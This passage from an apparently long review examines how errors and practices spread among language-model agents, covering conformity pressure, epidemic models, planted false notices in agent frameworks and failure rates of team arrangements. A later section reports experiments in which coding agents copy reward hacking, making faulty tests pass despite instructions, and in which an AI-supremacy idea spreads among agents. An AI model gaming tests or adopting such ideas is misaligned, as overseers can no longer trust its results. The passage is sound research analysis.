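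Some of this yielding is reasonable. A model that is right about 80% of the time should often defer to five competent, independent peers who all disagree with it. The peers in this experiment were neither, because they were all arguing for an answer chosen in advance. The models mistakenly treated a coordinated campaign as several separate opinions. The experiment therefore measures how a single agent responds to pressure, not how often a group of honest agents would reach a false consensus by itself.

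The number of peers mattered for the two models on which Xu and colleagues tested it, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When peers simply agreed, the share of correct answers lost rose from about 37% with one peer to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. When peers had assigned roles, the effect peaked at six peers and then declined, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they did alone.

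Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group made the models suspicious. That suspicion could also explain why the models did better than they did alone, because a model that recognizes an attempt to push one option can rule it out, which makes a multiple-choice question easier.

The study also tested whether false beliefs lasted, by giving the model a summary of the discussion in a new conversation. The results for the version with roles contradict each other. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers but was wrong on 39.3% of all questions, which is impossible if it was wrong on 17.6% to begin with. The results from immediately after the discussion are therefore safer to rely on.

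### Errors over several rounds

In the Mandela study, only one agent could change its answer. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents exchange answers over five rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and answered 1,317 factual questions, most of them from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Jamshidi split the answers into individual claims and measured how many were false.

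The groups ran under four conditions: no interference, one agent planting false claims, two agents planting matching false claims, and a claim-checking program biased towards accepting false ones.

| Condition | False claims in round 1 | False claims in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| One agent plants false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Two agents plant matching claims | 7.1% | 11.2% |
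| Biased checker | 8.9% | 16.4% |

Errors grew only when someone had introduced them deliberately or corrupted the checking, not through conversation alone. The comparison between one and two planting agents is weak evidence about coordination, because the single agent planted more false claims in total than the pair did (2,720 versus 2,185).

Jamshidi reports that the score for confidence in false claims fell over the first two rounds when one agent planted claims, from 0.66 to 0.54, and when two did. It rose only with the biased checker, from 0.60 to about 0.65. A false claim could therefore become more common without the agents becoming more confident in it. The checker may have raised confidence because the agents treated its approval as independent evidence, but the experiment doesn't isolate that explanation.

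The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. One gives a false-claim rate of 1.8% without interference instead of 0.6%, and another lists Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than the one in the experiment's description, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact figures. In a separate comparison, six agents without any defence made slightly fewer false claims than a single agent (11.8% against 13.1%), although their error rate rose over the rounds.

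### Whether larger models yield sooner

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (May 2026), argues that more capable models are worse at resisting a mistaken consensus, because larger models write more persuasive justifications and later agents then defer to them more readily.

In one experiment, four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, assessed 5,760 invented loan applications. They assessed each application one after another, and each agent could see everything the earlier agents had written. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

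The agents almost never corrected each other, but high agreement alone does not prove deference. All four ran on the same model and read the same application, so they might have agreed just as often without seeing each other's decisions. We would need to compare how often the large models agreed when they judged separately. Bajaj and colleagues ran this condition but report only its approval rates. They also give no table for the agreement and correction figures, and the models they tested (Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) date from 2024.

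Another of the paper's results counts against its claim that sensitivity to agent order does not shrink with scale. Changing the order shifted the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points with the 3-billion-parameter model, but by only about 21 points with the larger ones. Larger models may follow the first agent more faithfully and yet depend less on which agent goes first, perhaps because their first judgements differ less between roles.

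The Mandela study did not find a consistent effect of model size either. GPT-5 lost 27.4% of its correct answers when its peers agreed on a wrong one, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4o-mini. But size made almost no difference in the Qwen3 family, where the models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters lost 67.9%, 69.0% and 67.0%. How developers train a model may matter more than its size.

Bajaj and colleagues also describe how a cautious remark can change meaning as it passes along a chain. When an earlier agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers often took this to signal hidden danger. Application denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. An agent can thus pass on a more definite judgement than the one it received.

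### When reading other answers helps

In the model of Choi and colleagues, right and wrong answers have equal influence, but debate can improve beliefs if right answers have more. To see how much this might help, they ran a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a simple vote. This version requires an answer key, so the result shows only what debate could achieve if agents never abandoned a right answer.

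The theoretical disagreement is mainly about whether agents can recognize a right answer without an answer key. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat a majority vote. Hu and colleagues assume that each agent's answer reflects an underlying idea of what the question is about. In their model, agents read one another's answers and shift towards the idea that best fits those answers. If at least one first answer fits the correct idea better than it fits any other idea, and some further conditions hold, debate is more likely than a vote on the first answers to produce the right answer.

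The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents read answers. The first assumes that every answer counts equally, regardless of quality, while the second assumes that an answer has more influence if it fits the correct idea better. The second proof also assumes that agents' answers are independent once the underlying idea is fixed, which is doubtful for copies of one model with the same blind spots.

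Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the missing ability to the count model directly. After reading the other answers, an agent also adds counts based on its own criticism of them. If this criticism gives the right answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does, the belief tends to move towards the truth. The expected gain in one round is

*d* / (*S* + *C*),

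where *S* is the agent's total count before the round, *C* is the number of counts it adds, and *d* is how many more of the critical counts go to the right answer than its current belief would give it.

Suppose an agent has counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 against, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads five answers and adds two counts of its own. If it split those two counts according to its belief, 1.2 would go to the right answer. If its criticism raises that to 1.6 on average, *d* is 0.4 and the expected belief rises by 0.4/12, to 0.633. With the same *d*, the next two rounds bring it to about 0.654 and 0.670. The gains shrink because the total count keeps growing. If bad arguments tend to persuade the agent, *d* is negative and debate lowers its expected belief in the right answer.

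Liu and colleagues also note that agents' answers become more alike as they read the same material, which lowers the effective number of votes. Together, the two effects could explain why debates often help in early rounds, when there is still room for correction, but then stop helping or do harm as further rounds mostly make the agents more similar.

Confidence can serve the same purpose as criticism if it tracks correctness. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. They trained the models to score their own answers accurately and to consider other agents' scores. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent keeps a count for each answer and adds a tenth of the score whenever it reads that answer. It starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, then reads three right answers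 scored 8 and two wrong ones scored 5. Its belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64. If the right answers are scored 5 and the wrong ones 8, its belief falls to 0.56.

Untrained models often sound sure when they are wrong, so asking them for their confidence may not help. In one of Jamshidi's tables, GPT-5.3 had an average confidence of 95% but was right 72% of the time. In another, its confidence was 90% and its accuracy was 78%. GPT-5.3 also contributed more to the spread of false claims than either of the other models.

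Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the first answers more varied by collecting more than they needed and starting the debate with a selection that contained as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that an agent proposes the right answer, but it doesn't help the agents recognize it. They report that their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

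Giving agents different roles is another way to vary the answers. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of only five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, voting still scored higher.

Communication can also make an agent more careful, as one agent's warning to another did in Case Study 16 of "Agents of Chaos". A warning adds evidence if the sender has seen something the receiver has not, whereas Ben's message about the lease added none. But greater caution does not show that the agent became more accurate, and a single episode cannot show whether a false warning would have had the same effect.

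## How one mistake spreads from agent to agent

An agent that accepts a false claim can pass it to the agents that read its output, and they can pass it on to others, much as an infection spreads through a population. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard epidemic model to this process in *From Spark to Fire*. They also planted errors in teams of agents built with six popular frameworks (software kits for running several agents together) and designed a defence that tracks where each claim came from.

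### An epidemic model for claims

In the model, an agent adopts a claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. If Ada misreads the lease and Ben replies that notice must go out by 31 January, he has adopted her wrong date without repeating it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

Two numbers govern the spread. The first, *b*, is the chance that reading one agent's message leads another agent to adopt the claim. The second, *d*, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether through checking, correction or forgetting. If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim now, its probability in the next round is

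(1 − *d*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *b* *s*ⱼ)],

where the product ∏ runs over all the agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it and now adopts it. The square bracket is the probability that at least one incoming message succeeds, on the assumption that each message is a separate, independent attempt.

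Repetition is therefore assumed to be persuasive. With *b* = 0.37, one message has a 37% chance of converting a reader, and four messages have an 84% chance, even if all four come from the same misreading.

Xie and colleagues fitted *b* = 0.37 and *d* = 0.025 to a mesh of five agents that all read one another. If one of the five starts with the error, the equation gives these probabilities:

| Round | First agent | Each of the other four | Expected share of agents |
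|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37% | 49% |
| 2 | 96% | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 92% |

In the first round, each of the other agents reads one message that contains the error. In the second, each may read several, so each is more likely to adopt it. The expected share of agents that hold the error eventually settles at about 97%, because an agent that drops it soon reads it again.

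### The growth condition and the one-way chain

While few agents hold an error, the equation simplifies. Nearly every agent is still free to adopt the claim, and the chance of adopting it is roughly *b* times the expected number of senders that hold it. The error then grows or shrinks by a factor that tends towards

1 − *d* + *bλ*,

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the communication graph. This number measures how fast copies of a message would multiply if every agent kept forwarding everything to all its readers. For a full mesh of *n* agents it is *n* − 1. An error grows early on if the factor exceeds 1, which means that

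*bλ* > *d*.

For the mesh of five, *bλ* is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above *d*, which is 0.025. The growth factor is 2.455, which takes the share from 20% to 49% in one round. Faster recovery could not reverse this inequality, because *d* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. To reverse it, the agents would have to be less ready to adopt the claim or read fewer messages.

The condition gives the wrong impression for a chain. Xie and colleagues built theirs with links in one direction only, from each agent to the next. No message ever returns to an earlier agent, so *λ* is exactly zero and *bλ* can't exceed *d*. Yet the error reached 92% of the agents. The table shows their fitted values next to the eigenvalues of the graphs they describe:

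| Five-agent topology | *b* | *d* | Largest eigenvalue | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The full equation handles the chain correctly. If the first agent holds the error, the expected share of agents holding it rises from 20% to 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over four rounds. The first agent doesn't read any other agent's output, so once it drops the error it cannot pick it up again, and the error would eventually die out. But at *d* = 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the error would take about 138 rounds to fall by half, so a team that finishes its work in five rounds would deliver the error long before then.

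The condition therefore shows whether an error can sustain itself by circulating among agents, not whether it will reach the end of a pipeline. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar threshold but require every agent to be able to reach every other (irreducibility), a requirement that a one-way chain doesn't meet.

Niu and colleagues also separate steps that Xie and colleagues combine in *b*. An agent receives a claim, may reject it before repeating it, and may correct itself afterward. This distinction matters when more links lead to more errors, because the agents may have become easier to persuade or may simply have heard the claim more often.

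A test with six copies of the model Grok 4.3 varied only the number of exposures to an error. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and a neighbour's false report always had a stated reliability of 80%. Two of the six private sources were rated below 80%, so an agent that always trusted the higher-rated source would adopt the error in a third of cases. Grok trusted the higher-rated source in all 420 decisions. Raising the number of links per agent from two to five increased the average number of neighbours who immediately adopted the error from 0.67 to 1.67, while the rate per exposure stayed at one third. The design fixed that rate in advance, so the test doesn't measure how easily Grok would accept a mistake in ordinary work.

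### What the fitted values measure

The epidemic model's close fit is limited evidence about how false beliefs spread, because Xie and colleagues estimated *b* and *d* by measuring only repetition. They gave one agent a meaningless random codeword and counted another agent as infected when its output contained that exact string. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. Their definition of adoption, however, requires an agent to rely on a claim, not merely repeat it. The value 0.37 is therefore the chance of passing on a codeword, and the chance of believing a false statement could be quite different.

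The method also partly explains the near-zero recovery rates. Once every agent in a trial had repeated the codeword, Xie and colleagues counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, so no later recovery could appear in the data. Agents also had no reason to correct the codeword, because it was meaningless. And the fit used only four points on each curve, so many other pairs of values might have fit about as well.

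The fitted *b* ranges from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. It should be roughly the same in every topology if it measured only how susceptible the agents are. The difference may arise because an agent with four messages to read pays less attention to each, but the experiment does not test this.

Evidence on actual false answers also conflicts with the assumption that each message is an independent attempt to persuade. In the Mandela study by Xu and colleagues, one peer was about as persuasive as the mesh value of *b* would imply. At that rate, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time, but seven peers made models abandon only about 56% of their correct answers. The epidemic model probably exaggerates the effect of hearing the same error from many agents.

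Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of deliberate attacks, in which the agents passed on meaningful claims. The typical gap between the model and the data was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codewords. The fitted values of *b* also differed widely between two frameworks that both use a chain, at 0.99 and 0.59. The paper therefore describes the growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

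### A planted notice in six frameworks

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted how many of the three or four agents in each team used the notice or passed it on.

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Final share holding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
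| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time, while in stars it spread to the workers once the central agent had adopted it. In meshes, it reached every agent within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not stop the error. The reviewer in the LangChain team, for example, saw only the documents earlier agents had produced. Such a reviewer can check whether the documents agree, but it has no outside record to show that a notice is outdated.

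These rates are weak evidence of how gullible the agents were. System instructions carry the operator's authority, so the first agent had good reason to follow the notice, and its teammates had good reason to believe a colleague about where the data was. The experiment shows how efficiently a team spreads what its first member treats as true, but not how often an agent's own mistake would spread as far.

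The results were quite different when Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. A plainly stated claim reached the finished product in fewer than one in eight runs in almost every setting. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 47% of runs. Claims disguised to look credible reached the finished product far more often.

### The hub, the edge and the timing of corrections

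In the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted in the central agent infected 100% of the system in both. When the error started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One likely cause is that the central agent filters what its workers report.

The figures may also be low because the worker given the planted notice often failed to use it. If the figures are shares of agents, one infected worker in a team of four would already account for 25%, which is more than the averages of 10% and 16%. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it, so some workers may never have had the chance to use the notice.

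The epidemic model does not predict such a large difference. An error that starts with a worker should reach about 86% of the agents within three rounds, using the values fitted to the five-agent star. The model uses the same *b* for every link, but a supervisor may well accept far fewer claims from its workers than they accept from the supervisor.

Xie and colleagues also corrected the error at different times and counted how many rounds of erroneous work had built up by then. The average was 1.0 rounds at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. They call this "consensus inertia" and argue that late corrections conflict with a series of documents that depend on the error. That is plausible, but the count rises almost automatically with time. To show that teams resist late corrections, an experiment would have to compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

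All these experiments record adoption as yes or no, so an agent that partly accepts a claim, or relaxes a requirement because of it, can be counted either way.

### Errors that nobody planted

Agents often correct ordinary mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers inserted no errors in the main experiment. They scored the agents' claims from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

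When researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened 19.4%. Another 21.3% remained wrong, and 7.3% became worse. But agents also deleted or wrongly changed true claims, so factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even as the error score improved.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models. The reported averages are exactly consistent with GPT-5.3 going first in every main chain and Llama-3-70B, which had the lowest error score, going last in every three-agent chain. But order does not explain all of the improvement, because in separate runs that ended with GPT-5.3, the final score was about 0.33, well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first.

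The result fits Jamshidi's earlier six-agent experiment, in which the error rate stayed flat when nobody interfered. A planted claim may spread further than a spontaneous mistake because the experimenters choose one that is plausible and hard for other agents to check, whereas some spontaneous mistakes are easy to spot.

### When agents copy a practice

A practice can spread between agents even when none of them believes anything false. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how agents working on programming tasks copy reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

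Each problem in the main experiments included a test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with labels showing whether the automatic check had accepted each submission.

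Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In this experiment, the agents came up with the cheats themselves. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated, and Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the 68 lone agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of the 68 team agents that didn't read it.

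A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the effect came from the first example. If each cheat had an independent chance of converting the agent, as in the epidemic model, three cheats should have brought gpt-5.6-terra to about 89%. Further repetitions added less than this predicts, as in the Mandela study.

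Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, or it may simply show the agent a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which is evidence for the first explanation. But the rate was still high for a cheat that the team had officially condemned, which suggests that the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

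### Cheating in larger networks and on new tasks

To see whether cheating would spread beyond a small team, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

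The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the remaining 191 agents (11%) cheated, so most of the first cheats must have had a cause other than copying. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, compared with none in a team of the same size with an empty record. The spread also depends heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the large networks.

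Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on the next one in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if the first agent's record had been empty. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to depend on the full conversation remaining in the agent's context.

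Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking among other models. The researchers gave agents code that had passed its tests, written by a model whose training had led it to bypass tests, and counted how often the agents did the same on new tasks. After seeing ten examples of the more contagious of two tricks, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17% of the time, and GPT-5.5 almost never. Opus 4.7's copying rate reached only 19% for the other trick, which looked less like ordinary test code.

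Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate does not always indicate good behaviour, because an agent may fail to understand or reproduce the trick. Such a failure is unlikely for Opus 5.5, which identified the fault each time. Because of these differences, no single value of *b* describes language model agents in general.

Hu and colleagues also tested chains in which only the first agent had learned to bypass tests. On hard tasks, bypassing could persist after that agent left because later agents copied from one another. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it became more common, and the justifications for it in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally made bypassing less common.

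### Practices compared with beliefs

Beliefs seem to need more active promotion to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread ideas ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans through a team of six coding agents. An automated search first refined each idea over several generations to make it spread better. One agent then started with instructions to adopt and promote the idea. Another agent counted as converted only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file.

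Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all resisted the idea of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to it. When the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, few of the other agents adopted its idea.

In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, copied code was enough to spread cheating without anyone arguing for it. Agents cheated about as often with a chat message in which the cheater endorsed the method (53 of 84) as without one (54 of 84). An agent can run a copied program and see at once that it passes the tests, but it gets no such immediate reward for adopting a belief about whales or a lease.

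The effect of warnings also differed between studies. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to the spreading ideas. In Vaid's study, after a teammate's warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. Official acceptance made the warning much less effective. Xie and colleagues could not establish this from their count of erroneous rounds.

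The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and tasks, neither measured both kinds of spread in the same agents, and adopting an ideology is a bigger step than accepting a wrong date. Also, every task in Vaid's study had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, and agents may be less inclined to copy a cheat when honest work can succeed.

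## Whether the arrangement of agents contains or multiplies errors

A team of agents can fail more often than a single agent even if mistakes don't spread within the team, because each agent can make its own. The team's arrangement affects how many of those mistakes reach the final result.

### When one wrong part spoils the job

Suppose a job has *n* parts and a different agent does each one. Each part is wrong with probability *p*, and the job fails if any error survives. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives the chance of failure. If the errors are independent, it is

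1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is never more than *np*. The job therefore fails at most *n* times as often as a single part. If a checker catches a share *c* of the errors before the parts come together, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *c*) times.

With four parts and a 10% error rate for each, the unchecked job fails 34.4% of the time, or 3.4 times as often as one part. A checker that catches 75% of errors reduces this to 9.6%, or 0.96 times the failure rate of one part. When errors are rare, the checker has to catch about 1 − 1/*n* of them, where *n* is the number of parts, to bring the job back to the failure rate of one part. That is three quarters for four parts and nine tenths for ten.

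These factors compare a whole job with one of its parts. A single agent that did all four parts, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 34.4% of the time. The bound therefore describes how the risk of failure grows with the number of parts, whether one agent does them or several. Splitting the job among agents raises the failure rate only if they make more errors than one agent would, for example because Ben doesn't know what Ada assumed.

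Majority voting reduces errors. If three agents with a 10% error rate answer the same question independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each agent instead does a third of a job that succeeds only if every part is right, the job fails 27.1% of the time.

Shared errors lower the effective number of votes, but they make a split job fail less often because the errors are concentrated in fewer jobs. If all four parts were always right or wrong together, the job would fail only 10% of the time. However, a checker that runs on the same model as the workers may miss errors it would have made, which lowers *c*.

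### A comparison of five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on six benchmarks in which agents use tools over many steps:

- Single: one agent works alone for at most ten steps.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and their outputs go into the final result end to end, without any comparison or vote.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus.
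- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange a limited number of messages.

The study covered 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which date from 2025. All arrangements had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues say they also matched the total amount of reasoning. The matching is hard to verify because they report token budgets for the teams of 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's.

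The paper's most striking figures are its "trace-level" error amplification factors. The table sets them beside the average success rates and the failure ratios that follow from those rates:

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
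| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |

### What the factor of 17.2 means

Banu describes the factor in the first column as a ratio of error rates, though it is easy to take it to mean that independent teams make 17 times as many errors as a single agent. Banu also warns that 17.2 and 4.4 are not estimates of *n* or of the checker's detection rate. With three agents, the split-task bound cannot exceed 3.

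The success rates rule out the common reading. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues define the ratio of failure rates separately, as the "task-level" factor, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The two success rates appear to be averages over only four of the six benchmarks, and averaging over all six gives a ratio of about 1.1.

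According to the paper's methods, the trace-level factor measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens (units of text) in the records of each run, but they give no formula. The definition fits the independent teams poorly, because their agents never communicated and the paper's error counts show a coordination failure rate of zero for them. The 17.2 figure also can't be a multiple of total work, since these teams took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the same number to individual mistakes cascading into the final output, which probably encouraged the common reading.

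The factor is also a poor guide to performance. Decentralized teams had the second-highest factor and the highest success rate. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each of several measures contributed to performance. With the other measures included, the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.658, where the usual threshold is 0.05). It did interact significantly with task difficulty (*p* = 0.022), and a high factor was associated with worse performance on tasks that single agents did well.

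But the regression is a weak test. The paper assigns each arrangement one value of the factor for all benchmarks, and does the same for overhead, message density, redundancy and efficiency. Data from five arrangements cannot separate the effects of these five measures. The result therefore doesn't support using the factor as a predictor, but it doesn't show that errors are unimportant either.

Above all, the figure of 17.2 cannot show that interaction multiplies errors, because it belongs to the one team arrangement without any interaction.

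### Errors in teams that communicate

The study's direct counts of factual errors are more informative. Teams that communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial questions. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Interaction therefore lowered factual error in this study, although the effect varied with the type of error:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
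|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omitting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Centralized teams kept track of earlier information best, probably because the orchestrator saw every worker's output. Hybrid teams had the most elaborate communication and the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Their numerical errors also increased as rounding mistakes passed from agent to agent.

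Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks. Centralized teams completed 46.3% of tasks and single agents 46.6%. Kim and colleagues suggest that messages between agents take up capacity that a single agent would use for the task.

### Why results differ by task

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table shows how two of the team arrangements changed the success rate, as a percentage of the single agent's rate:

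| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

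The financial questions divided naturally into parts. One agent could look at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the orchestrator could combine the results. Independent teams also did much better than a single agent on these questions, even though their error amplification factor was 17.2 and nothing checked their work.

PlanCraft tasks are short sequences of steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were redundant, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could see the inventory. In this example, the team wasted effort on coordination, so it could do worse than the single agent without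 any agent passing on a false claim.

The study's most robust statistical finding is that adding agents helps little once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks. Individual comparisons are less reliable. The two software benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so their results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

Whether an independent team does worse than a single agent also depends on the model. In a later check on BrowseComp-Plus, an independent team of GPT-5.2 agents completed 35% of tasks, while a single agent completed 45%. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the independent team did slightly better, completing 40% against the single agent's 36%.

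### Larger groups and shared preferences

Adding agents can make a group's choice more predictable without necessarily making it more accurate. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Most groups reached group-wide agreement, although nobody told the agents to do so.

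With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", individual agents started with no preference. The chance that a group settled on "African" nevertheless rose with its size:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

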